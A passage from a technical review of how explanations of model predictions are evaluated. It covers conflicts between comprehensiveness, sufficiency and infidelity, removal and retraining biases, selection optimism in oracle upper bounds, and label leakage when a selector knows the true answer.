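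Conjunction has the opposite effect. In the AND model, removing x₁ and x₃ breaks both pairs and reduces the output to 0, so comprehensiveness is perfect. Keeping only x₁ and x₃ also gives an output of 0, which is the worst possible sufficiency. The best subset for sufficiency is x₁ and x₂, which still loses 0.3. Retrieved passages behave like f₃ when they repeat the same fact and like f₄ when they answer a question only in combination.

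Shapley values can't resolve the conflict. For both f₃ and f₄, they are 0.35 each for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 each for x₃ and x₄, because the members of each pair are interchangeable. On f₃, their ranking has the best possible comprehensiveness but a sufficiency of 0.4, when 0.325 was attainable. On f₄, it has the best possible sufficiency but a comprehensiveness of 0.85, when 0.925 was attainable.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats sufficiency and necessity as separate targets, with a separate optimisation problem for finding small necessary subsets. It calls a subset sufficient if fixing only that subset keeps the average prediction within a chosen tolerance of the original. A stricter version requires the same of every larger set that contains the subset. When zeros replace the missing inputs, x₁ and x₃ pass both tests on the OR model at a tolerance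 of zero.

Other metrics have ceilings that are too easy or impossible to reach. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a test of whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and on a baseline. Giving every input a score of 0.25 passes this test perfectly on all four models. Edin and colleagues consider sensitivity-n, which compares the summed scores of any removed inputs with the resulting change in output. No attribution can fully satisfy it for x₁ OR x₂. Removing either input alone changes nothing, so both scores must be 0, but removing both changes the output by 1, so the scores must also add up to 1.

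### Normalising the score

To compare models, Edin and colleagues rescale each AOPC score by the range attainable for that model and input:

normalised score = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

One equation in the paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give the best ordering a score of 0, but the paper's algorithm uses the version above. With that version, the correct attributions for f₁ and f₂ both have a normalised comprehensiveness of 1. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.4 on f₁, about 0.45 on f₂ and 1 on f₃. It can't occur on f₄, because even the worst ordering gets 0.65.

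They then measured the limits for real language models, trying every possible order for texts of up to 12 words and using beam search for longer ones. The average upper limits mentioned earlier, both measured on short Yelp reviews, are 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp.

For four of the five collections of longer texts, keeping five orderings at each step of the search was enough for stable limits. AG-News, a set of news articles, required 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words there have an effect only when several are removed together, as x₁ and x₂ do in the OR model. Removing the first of these words brings no benefit on its own, so a narrow search may drop the right ordering. If the search misses the true upper limit, the normalised score is too high.

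Normalising changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after, where 1 means the order stayed the same.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
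| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Sufficiency on SNLI is the one exception. For a single model and text, normalising cannot change the order of the methods, because it subtracts the same number from every score and then divides every result by the same number. But it can change the order of their averages across texts, because texts with a narrow range gain weight.

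A researcher who only wants to rank methods on one model therefore usually doesn't need the limits. Comparing models requires them, but Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw scores across models. Some differences between models remain after normalising. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached 0.75 of the attainable range for a BERT model trained on film reviews and 0.44 for the RoBERTa counterpart. Edin and colleagues suggest that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as independent features, fit the RoBERTa model badly, but they haven't tested this.

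### Three metrics, three winners

Normalisation puts different models on one scale but does not help to choose between metrics. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if they can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness can. They prove that a third metric, infidelity, conflicts with both. Infidelity tests the attribution scores themselves by using them to predict how the output changes when the input is altered. It is the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes, averaged over many alterations, so lower is better.

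Their proof is a single example with four features. The model's score is 20 with all four present and 0 with one or none. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The example also needs the scores for four pairs:

- features 1 and 2 only: 1
- features 3 and 4 only: 6
- features 2 and 3 only: 7
- features 1 and 4 only: 5

The evaluator compares three attributions, taking the top two features of each as its selected subset. To compute infidelity, it alters the input by removing each of the four features on its own.

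| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| B = (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| C = (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

A scores best on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet its top two features score worst of the three selections on the other two metrics. This happens because feature 1 adds 12 points when the other three features are present but only 1 point when only feature 2 is present. The example doesn't depend on a strange model, since adding a feature never lowers the score.

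Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A list of selected features might mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the intended use has to determine which meaning applies.

One example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would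 give the applicant no reason to check it.

This is a practical example of the AND model, and it seems to favour a metric that removes one factor at a time. But Shanklin and colleagues also give the OR case, in which a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a one-at-a-time metric gives neither any importance. The purpose of the notice is therefore a reason against the Shapley ranking, but it doesn't determine which rule should replace it.

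### The removal rule is part of the metric

The formula for comprehensiveness does not specify what the model receives in place of a removed unit. In a medical example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), an image classifier correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, and still did so when it received only part of the relevant region. Blacking out irrelevant regions instead changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

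The bias from removing parts of an input was measured by comparing how often a model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with random parts removed. If removal were neutral, these frequencies would be about the same. Filling the removed parts with an average colour instead of black did not reliably reduce the bias, and results for such replacements varied across the image, text and tabular data tested.

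The consequences are worse for an oracle than for an ordinary explanation, because a search for the highest comprehensiveness will choose irrelevant patches if blacking them out lowers the score more than hiding the tumour does. The upper bound is then correct for that removal rule, but part of its value comes from the model's reaction to black patches. This is consistent with the earlier experiment on short film reviews, in which the classifier that had also trained on inputs with missing words had a maximum comprehensiveness seven points lower than the ordinary classifier's.

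Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute. They leave the model unchanged and fit a linear adjustment to its outputs, so that the prediction on a masked input matches the model's own prediction on the intact one. With this adjustment, LIME and SHAP (a method that estimates Shapley values) had better sufficiency on the brain scans. Some of that gain is expected, because sufficiency measures how well the original prediction is preserved under masking, and the adjustment is fitted to preserve it. The adjusted model is also a new scoring model, so it needs its own upper bound.

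### Retraining changes the question

A more drastic remedy is to train a new model on inputs with parts missing. The best-known test of this kind is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator removes the explanation's highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy is better because it suggests that the removed pixels were important.

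ROAR trains a new model on inputs with pixels removed, so unfamiliar inputs are less of a problem. But the score then depends on how well this new model, rather than the original, can predict the correct label from the remaining pixels. The best subset for ROAR consists of the pixels that carry the most information about the label, whether or not the original model used them.

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that an attribution can score better on ROAR while containing less information about the model. In their example, an input consists of two coin flips, and the label is the first flip. An attribution names one of the flips, depending on the model and explanation method, and is equally likely to name either. Removing the named flip destroys the label in half the cases. An attribution that always names the first flip gets a perfect ROAR score, because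 removing that flip always destroys the label, but it contains no information about the model.

A similar effect occurs with real images. A retrained bird classifier had an accuracy of 71 percent when half of each image was removed at random, pixel by pixel, but only 28 percent when half was removed as a single random rectangle. Neither removal uses any information about the model, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the removed area.

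Blurry attributions make the removed areas more like rectangles. Song and colleagues blurred existing attributions, without using the model or the image, and repeated the test on three datasets. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant meant to limit leakage through the shape of the mask. Some improvements were small, and Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, showed no clear pattern.

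Song and colleagues argue that blurring cannot add information about the model, so a better score isn't evidence of a more informative attribution. They are right, but blurring might still make a noisy attribution more accurate, as averaging does with any noisy measurement. The random rectangles are stronger evidence because they contain no information about the model that could be made more accurate.

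ROAR can also underrate good explanations. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that a model need not use every informative feature. If an explanation correctly leaves out the features the model ignores, they stay in the data and the new model learns from them. Negative scores cause a further problem. A feature that two classes share may count against the predicted class because it fits the other class better. It then ranks at the bottom and survives the removal, although it is informative about the label.

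Cai and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods on three small image datasets. With 90 percent of the features removed, all three methods did worse than random under ROAR. Integrated gradients was the best of the three on one dataset and the worst on another. Cai and colleagues then kept the top-ranked features instead of removing them, retrained, and counted higher accuracy as better. Integrated gradients came first on all three datasets under this metric.

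They regard this reversal as a sign that the second test is sounder, because theory predicts that integrated gradients should win. That reasoning is partly circular, since the purpose of a test is to find out which method is better. The two tests also measure different things, much as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do, so a reversal need not mean that either test is broken. Integrated gradients also did not win everywhere, as its results under the keep-based tests were close to random on a larger transformer model.

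To stay closer to the original model, Cai and colleagues recommend retraining only its final layer, on a tenth of the data. This keeps the features the model has learned and is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

### Tuning the settings to favour a method

Because so many settings are open, an evaluator can choose them to get a particular winner. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, did this deliberately. They compared three methods:

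- saliency, which uses the gradient of the output
- KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer

The metric was the area under the curve of the model's score as important pixels are removed, so lower is better. On images of handwritten digits, saliency did better when random noise replaced the pixels, scoring 20.2 against 25.2 for LRP. When the pixels were blurred instead, LRP did better, scoring 19.3 against 23.0 for saliency.

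They then searched 18 combinations of settings, all based on common choices in the literature: three sizes of removal step, three kinds of replacement, and attributions with or without normalisation. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first by choosing the settings.

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual choice | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
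| Chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

The margins between saliency and KernelSHAP are tiny, and choosing settings to favour one method did not always make it win. On images of clothing and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, saliency won whichever method the settings were meant to favour. But on the X-rays, the scores of all three methods roughly doubled between some settings, so an upper bound found under one combination of settings can't be used under another.

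As a safeguard, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks. LRP and KernelSHAP ranked nearly equal, with saliency behind, although saliency had won on three of the four datasets under the usual settings. Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to include. It also mixes removal rules that may suit the data with others that don't.

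### Can one explanation satisfy every metric?

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that a single explanation can be optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once. Four of these measure the correlation between the summed scores of a set of units and the effect of removing that set. The other six remove or insert units in ranked order, as AOPC does. If the argument applied generally, one oracle would be enough for all ten.

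Their theorem starts from an attribution that achieves the highest possible correlation for every collection of sets. The proof then has two main steps:

1. Take any two sets of units. The one with the higher summed score must have at least as large an effect when removed. Otherwise, some other attribution would order these two sets correctly and have a higher correlation on them, which contradicts the starting assumption.
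2. The top-ranked units have the highest summed score of any set of their size. By step 1, removing them has the largest possible effect at every size, so no other ranking can do better at any point along the curve.

The argument assumes that such an attribution exists. The theorem does not prove this, and the OR model is a counterexample. Removing x₁ and x₂ has a larger effect than removing x₁ and x₃ (0.7 against 0), so x₂ must score higher than x₃. But removing x₃ and x₄ has a larger effect than removing x₂ and x₄ (0.3 against 0), so x₃ must also score higher than x₂, and no attribution can satisfy both conditions.

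The AND model fails in the same way, and so does the example from Shanklin and colleagues. In that example, the single removals force feature 1 to score highest, followed by 2, 3 and 4. Features 1 and 2 should therefore have a larger joint effect than features 3 and 4, but the joint effect is 14 for features 1 and 2 and 19 for features 3 and 4.

The two linear models satisfy the condition, and for them the correct attribution is the best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The theorem is therefore useful for models whose units contribute more or less independently, but it doesn't rule out conflicts between metrics in models whose units interact.

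Guo and colleagues train a neural network to produce explanations with a high correlation, starting from the outputs of existing methods that pass a filter based on the same ten metrics. They tested the network on 12 combinations of model and dataset and ranked all methods on each metric. Their network had the best average rank on every combination, though it tied with other methods on two.

The network's average rank across the ten metrics ranged from 1.8 to 4.4, where 1 would mean ranking first on every metric. On ImageNet, its average rank against 14 other methods was between 3.3 and 4.4, so other methods must have ranked above it on some metrics. Two of those methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, used only ten samples per explanation, which is very few for sampling-based methods.

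The correlations suggest that the network is a good compromise rather than a common optimum. If it had found the attribution in the theorem, sets with larger summed scores would always have larger effects, so the correlation between the two across sets would be high. The correlation was 0.79 on a small health dataset, but only 0.03 for one of the ImageNet models. Either training failed to find the right attribution for that model or none exists.

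For some models, a good compromise between metrics may be enough. In Zhou and Shah's film-review experiment, the ordering found by beam search beat all five existing methods on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so the conflict between the two can't have been severe. An evaluator can also check for conflicts directly by swapping one unit for another. If the swap raises the effect of removing one set and lowers the effect of removing a different set, the theorem's condition fails for that input, and the evaluator has to choose a metric before looking for an upper bound.

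## Why choosing after the fact inflates the score

Even with a fixed metric and removal rule, the best subset's score is often too high. A language model that samples its answers may give "1923" on one run and "1932" on the next, so an evaluator can only estimate how well a subset works. The subset with the highest estimate may be the best one, or it may have scored well by chance.

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, call the resulting excess *selection optimism*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, had already described the same problem for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best.

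### Two worked cases

Suppose the model reads each of the ten bridge passages separately and has a 0.5 probability of giving the right year from any of them. The evaluator samples one answer per passage, and the oracle picks a passage that produced the right year. The oracle fails only if all ten answers are wrong, which happens with probability 2^−10 if the answers are independent. Its success rate is therefore 1 − 2^−10, or about 0.999, although every passage has a true success rate of 0.5.

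Sampling more answers per passage reduces the excess slowly. The highest of the ten observed success rates averages 0.74 with ten answers per passage and still about 0.58 with a hundred.

Adding more questions does not reduce the inflation, because the oracle chooses again for every question and each one contributes the same excess. A test with a thousand such questions would again give about 0.999, and the small margin of error would make that inflated score look trustworthy.

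For the second case, suppose that twenty subsets have no effect on the output and that each measured effect contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the twenty measurements averages about 0.19, while the measurement for a subset that an explanation named in advance averages 0. The evaluator would therefore report an oracle gap of about 0.19 on average, even though no subset is better than the one the explanation named.

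The general result is short. Write Xᵢ for the measured score of subset i and μᵢ for its true expected score. Then

E[max Xᵢ] ≥ max μᵢ

because the maximum is at least as large as any particular Xᵢ, including that of the truly best subset. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the two sides are equal only if the truly best options are certain to come out on top. If any luck could put another subset first, the oracle's score is too high on average.

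### How the excess grows with the number of subsets

Tian and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the excess. If the evaluator picks the highest of K noisy scores, the winner's score exceeds its own true value by at most

σ√(2 ln K)

on average. Here σ is the standard deviation of normally distributed noise, or the corresponding parameter for noise with similarly thin tails.

The proof is standard. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest error is no greater than the sum of the exponentials for all K errors. Each term in that sum has an expected value of at most exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln K)/t + tσ²/2. Setting t = √(2 ln K)/σ minimizes this expression and gives the limit. The errors don't need to be independent, so the limit still holds when subsets share passages or random seeds.

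The next table shows the limit for σ = 0.1, along with the actual average excess when all subsets are equally good and their errors are independent and normal.

| Number of subsets | Where the number comes from | Average excess | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A very small comparison | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 20 | The second worked case | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 120 | All sets of three passages out of ten | 0.26 | 0.31 |
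| 1,023 | All non-empty sets of ten passages | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of subsets, but that number grows very fast with the number of units. Ten passages have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and there are 17 trillion ways to choose ten words from a hundred. In the second case, the limit on the excess is 0.78, so an exhaustive search with noisy scores could produce a high maximum score from noise alone.

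Tian and colleagues needed the limit on selection optimism for a search similar to greedy selection, in which a language model repeatedly proposed changes to the prompts and tools around another model, and they kept the best candidate in each round. The score from a single run on their 48 planning tasks had a standard deviation of 0.023. With 10 to 30 candidates, selection optimism could therefore reach 0.05 to 0.06, more than the 0.035 they had set as the smallest difference worth interpreting. Averaging four runs per candidate halved the limit.

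They also remeasured the winner after every accepted change, before starting the next round. The same precaution matters for a greedy oracle. If passage 9 had a lucky score in the first step, every pair in the second step would have to beat an inflated score, and the search might stop too early.

### Expected effects and realised outcomes

Researchers use "oracle" for two kinds of knowledge that lead to very different scores: how well each subset works on average, and what happened on the particular run being scored.

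Statisticians have long used the first kind. Donoho and Johnstone introduced a well-known version in 1994, and *Oracle Inequalities and Nonparametric Function Estimation* (Johnstone, 1998) explains it. A statistician has n noisy measurements of n unknown quantities, and either keeps each measurement or replaces it with zero. Keeping it gives an average squared error of ε², the noise variance. Replacing it with zero gives a squared error of μ², where μ is the true value. An oracle who knows the true values would keep a measurement only if μ² is larger than ε². The resulting total error, the sum of the smaller of ε² and μ² for each quantity, is the *ideal risk*.

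No method can reach the ideal risk from the data alone, but it is a useful benchmark because real methods can get reasonably close. One such method shrinks every measurement towards zero and discards those smaller than √(2 ln n) noise standard deviations, roughly the largest value that noise alone would produce among n measurements. Its error is at most 2 ln n + 1 times the sum of the ideal risk and ε². For large n, no method can guarantee a much better factor without further assumptions about the unknown quantities.

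This oracle knows the true values but not the noise. Suppose a true value equals one noise standard deviation, ε. Keeping the measurement and replacing it with zero then both give an average squared error of ε², so the ideal risk is ε². Someone who could also see the noise would keep the measurement when the noise was small and use zero otherwise. The average squared error would fall to about 0.52ε², only because this person knows how each measurement turned out.

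The first worked case has the same structure. An oracle given the expected effects would score 0.5, because all ten passages have a success rate of 0.5. The oracle given the sampled answers scores 0.999. An explanation method with good access to the model might approach 0.5, but no method could approach 0.999, because the difference depends on answers the model has not yet sampled when the method chooses.

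### Measurements from model routing

The clearest measurements of this inflation come from two other problems, choosing among language models and choosing among annotators. The same mathematics applies to choosing among subsets of the input, because in each case the option with the highest noisy score is picked.

Routing is the problem of choosing the best language model for each question. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks and collected ten answers from each model to each question. The usual oracle picks the model with the highest observed success rate on each question, and its score is that same rate. They compared this score with an estimated score for an oracle that picks models by their true success rates. They also calculated the score of an oracle that picks a correct answer after seeing all the answers.

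| Benchmark | Best single model | Oracle with true rates (estimated) | Oracle with observed rates | Picks after one answer per model | Picks after ten answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8% | 49.1% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 77.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | 40.8% | 48.9% | 50.4% | 57.4% | 74.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
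| Average of all 16 | 82.4% | 88.8% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 95.2% |

The usual oracle overstated accuracy by up to 8.7 percent and by 1.2 percent on average, much less than in the worked cases. One likely reason is that the models were fairly consistent, and luck can't affect the score on a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. BigCodeBench had the largest error in the table, 4.5 points, while several benchmarks with scores near 100 percent had none.

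On BigCodeBench, an oracle that picks after the fact from one answer per model scores 17.6 points higher than the estimate for an oracle that knows the models' true success rates. The perfect score on GPQA Diamond is less informative than it looks, because its questions have four options and 21 models guessing independently would include the right answer 99.8 percent of the time.

Picking after the fact can still be a sensible way to use language models. A programmer with reliable tests can generate many programs and keep one that passes. Fowler and colleagues assume a judge that makes no mistakes and requires no resources, and good tests sometimes come close. An explanation method has no such judge, because recognising the winning subset requires knowing the correct answer.

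Fowler and colleagues report an error for cost of up to 88 percent, with an average of 37.5 percent, although the caption of their chart gives 68 and 23.8 percent. In their table, the usual oracle's costs are mostly too low, averaging 5.42 against a corrected 8.30, so the oracle exaggerates the savings, even though they call the error an overestimate. They attribute the larger error for cost to its more skewed distribution.

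### Two ways to correct the estimate

Fowler and colleagues correct the usual oracle in two ways, the first of which is extrapolation. They calculate the oracle's score using different numbers of answers per model, fit a curve to its decline, and estimate where the curve would level off with unlimited answers. In theory, the excess eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to a power of the number of answers, typically the square root. Their simulations followed this pattern only from about 50 answers onwards, so with ten answers per model they had to fit a more flexible curve. They acknowledge that extrapolating from so few answers is risky.

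The second correction is a statistical model of the results. It gives each question a difficulty and a topic, and each language model an aptitude for each topic. A small neural network turns these into a success probability, and the oracle picks the language model with the highest estimated probability instead of the highest observed success rate. If a weak language model happens to solve one hard question, its estimated probability on that question stays low because it did poorly on similar ones.

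This correction depends on assumptions about how difficulty and aptitude combine, which Fowler and colleagues call ad hoc. The estimated probabilities also have some error, so picking the highest one might still leave a slight upward bias. Fowler and colleagues checked both corrections against simulated data with known answers and against each other.

Extrapolation would apply unchanged to subsets of an input, since an evaluator can run each subset more times and measure how far the maximum score falls. The statistical model would need something to replace topics and aptitudes, such as an estimate of how much each passage helps alone and in pairs.

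### Measurements from annotation

The second problem comes from *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026), which used dialogues where several annotators had labelled the emotion in each turn. A statistical model is given some of the votes on one turn and predicts how the whole panel will vote on the next. If the budget covers only some of the votes, a policy chooses which turns get more of them.

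The usual oracle, which Wen and colleagues call clairvoyant, uses the next panel's actual votes to find the turns where extra votes would most improve the prediction, and adds them there. Part of its advantage comes from randomness in the votes, which no policy could have predicted.

They therefore added a second reference. Their best policy uses a regression to predict the benefit of extra votes from information available before annotation. The second reference uses the same kind of regression, fitted directly to the turns being evaluated, including their outcomes.

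| Dataset | Share of the clairvoyant oracle's gain that the policy achieved | Share of the second reference's gain |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 35% | 83% |
| M3ED | 41% | 93% |

These figures are for a budget of one vote per turn on average. The same policy looks poor against one reference and nearly optimal against the other. Dividing the percentages shows that the second reference achieved only about 42 to 44 percent of the clairvoyant oracle's gain. The rest of that gain could come from chance or from a pattern that this kind of regression can't represent, and the comparison can't separate the two.

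Wen and colleagues warn that the second reference is "not a deployable upper bound" either. It was fitted to the same outcomes used to score it, so its score is inflated, and a better kind of model might still beat it. On a third dataset, EmoWOZ, the policy did worse than spreading the votes evenly. The second reference barely improved on an even spread, which suggests that the available information was a poor guide to where extra votes would help.

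### Does this apply to deterministic models?

Many explanation metrics involve no sampling. With fixed weights and a fixed input, the probability that a model gives to "1932" is the same on every run, so an exact search finds the true maximum for that input, metric and removal rule. This is a good reason to score subsets by probabilities instead of sampled answers whenever the model provides them.

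But scoring can also be random. If the removal rule averages over random replacements for a missing word, a subset's score depends on which replacements the evaluator drew. Scores from metrics that require training new models also vary between training runs.

The correct answer can be noisy too. When annotators are evenly split on yes-or-no questions, the recorded answer is effectively a coin flip. If some passages lead a deterministic model to "yes" and others to "no", a label-aware oracle can match the recorded answer every time. No rule that chooses passages without seeing that answer could be right more than half the time. The clairvoyant oracle in the annotation study benefits from the same kind of randomness.

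Even when the model is deterministic, the exact wording of the input is another source of luck. Suppose twenty subsets are equally good on average across many rewordings of the bridge question, but each subset's score varies by about 0.1 from one wording to another. The best subset for any one wording will exceed the common average by about 0.19, as in the second worked case.

Whether this is an error depends on the claim. If the explanation concerns one output for one exact input, the maximum is real and doesn't have to carry over to other inputs. If the researcher claims that these passages matter for the *question*, the excess is selection optimism. Passage order can matter in the same way, as it did for the near-duplicates in the Nematov experiment. A maximum may also not carry over to other metrics, as Zhou and Shah found with their optimised orderings.

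Tian and colleagues similarly distinguish noise in measuring performance from whether improvements carry over to new tasks. Their limit on selection optimism covers only the noise on the 48 tasks used for selection, and they tested the final versions separately on 72 other tasks. For the smaller of their two main models, the gain was 0.143 on the original tasks and 0.133 on the new ones, so nearly all of it carried over.

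### Selecting on one set of draws and scoring on another

The most direct remedy is to use separate answers for the two steps:

1. Sample several answers for every candidate subset.
2. Choose the subset with the highest success rate.
3. Set those answers aside, sample new ones for the chosen subset, and report the new success rate.

Luck in the first step can still determine which subset wins, but it can't raise the score in the third step. In the first worked case, the new success rate averages 0.5, which is correct.

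This remedy is biased downward. The first step may choose a subset that isn't the best, and the new score is then an unbiased estimate for that inferior subset. Van Hasselt proves that this kind of estimate never exceeds the true maximum on average. Its average is too low whenever an inferior option has some chance of being chosen.

The table compares the two approaches for ten subsets, with ten sampled answers per subset in the selection step.

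| True success rates | True maximum | Same answers for both steps | New answers for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten subsets at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| One subset at 0.6, nine at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

In the second row, ten answers per subset are too few to identify the better subset reliably, so it is chosen only 23 percent of the time. With a hundred answers per subset, it would be chosen about two thirds of the time, and the average of the new scores would rise to about 0.57. The true maximum lies between the averages of the two approaches, so reporting both shows roughly how uncertain it is.

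Van Hasselt cites an earlier experiment with a classifier whose true error rate was 50 percent. Choosing the best settings and reporting their error on the same data gave 41.7 percent, while separating the two steps gave 54.2 percent. The original researchers attributed the overestimate to smaller training sets, but van Hasselt attributes it to the general bias from sometimes choosing inferior settings. In some problems, this bias is larger than the one it replaces. No estimator is unbiased in general, because finding the maximum exactly would require already knowing which option is best.

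Using separate data for choosing and scoring is difficult when data are scarce. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, point out that splitting a dataset leaves less of it for the choice, and that repeating the split many times can require a lot of computation. They derive a formula that estimates the bias and subtracts it, but it relies on small changes in continuous parameters, so it does not transfer directly to a choice between separate subsets.

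Sampled answers are much easier to handle than a fixed dataset because an evaluator can generate new ones at any time. After testing all 120 sets of three passages, the evaluator can score the winner again with extra runs for only that set. New labels or natural rewordings of a question take more work to get. In each case, the evaluator needs fresh draws of whatever might have raised the winner's score by chance.

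Reusing the old answers can be acceptable for testing whether something beats the winner. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies a developer who picks the best of several models on a set of test questions and later wants to know whether an updated version is better. The old model's inflated score usually makes the update look worse than it is, which guards against false claims of improvement. Reuse also saves money, since 256 new model runs provide 256 comparisons instead of 128.

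A lower average doesn't guarantee few false claims, so Chen and Li prove that their test keeps the error rate below a chosen level. The proof requires right-or-wrong scores and an update planned without looking at the test questions. An explanation that outscores an inflated oracle has passed a harder test than necessary, but one that falls short may have done so only because luck raised the oracle's score.

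Fresh answers remove the luck from the oracle's score, but the oracle still uses the correct answer to choose the subset. This label leakage would remain even with unlimited data.

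## How the true label leaks through the choice of inputs

An oracle that knows the true label can leave out evidence against it, so even a perfect predictor can score higher on the oracle's subset than on the complete input.

### An example with two bits

Suppose an input consists of two independent bits, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label y is also 0 or 1. The probability that y is 1 is 0.9 if both bits are 1, 0.1 if both are 0, and 0.5 if they differ.

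The predictor uses these exact probabilities and averages over the missing bit when it is given only one. It therefore assigns y = 1 a probability of (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7 when given a single 1, and assigns y = 0 the same probability when given a single 0.

The budget is one bit. The label-aware oracle reads y and shows a bit that equals y, if there is one. In the table, log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to the true label, so values closer to 0 are better.

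| What the predictor sees | Accuracy | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 0.70 | −0.509 |
| One bit, chosen without the label | 0.70 | −0.611 |
| One bit, chosen to favour the true label | 0.95 | −0.399 |

With both bits, the predictor is right 90 percent of the time when the bits match and 50 percent when they differ, which averages 70 percent. Any rule that picks one bit without knowing the label also gives 70 percent accuracy, but the predicted probabilities are less accurate, so the log-likelihood is worse.

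When the bits match, the oracle's choice makes no difference, and the predictor is again right 90 percent of the time. When they differ, one of them always equals y, so the oracle shows that one and the predictor is always right. The true label gets a probability of 0.7 in 95 percent of cases and 0.3 in the rest, so its average log probability is 0.95 × ln 0.7 + 0.05 × ln 0.3 = −0.399.

An oracle that could also show both bits or neither would do better still, with an accuracy of 0.975 and a log-likelihood of −0.260. It would show nothing when both bits pointed to the wrong label. All these figures are exact averages, so more data would not change them.

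The oracle's selections also describe the predictor poorly. Given the input (1, 0), the predictor weighs both bits, which cancel out, and gives each label a probability of 0.5. If the recorded label is 1, the oracle shows only x₁. If it is 0, the oracle shows only x₂. The input and the predictor's output are identical in the two cases, but the explanation changes, so it can't describe what the predictor did. Half of all inputs are mixed like this one.

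### What a selector can gain from knowing the class

Many attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, take the class to explain as an input and give different scores for different classes. Jethani and colleagues prove three lemmas about the cases where that class is the true label, where the method ignores the label, and where the class is the model's prediction.

According to Lemma 1, a method that uses the true label can select a subset with a higher average log-likelihood than the complete input. The two-bit oracle is one example, and the published proof uses another. In the proof's example, x₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, x₂ is always 0.5, and the probability that y is 1 is their average. The selector shows x₁ if it makes the true label more likely and otherwise shows x₂, which gives no information about the label because it is constant.

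For example, if x₁ is 0.2, the probability that y is 1 is 0.35. If y is 1, the selector shows the constant, which raises that probability to 0.5. If y is 0, the selector shows x₁, and the probability of 0 stays at 0.65. The selector's choice never lowers the probability of the true label and sometimes raises it.

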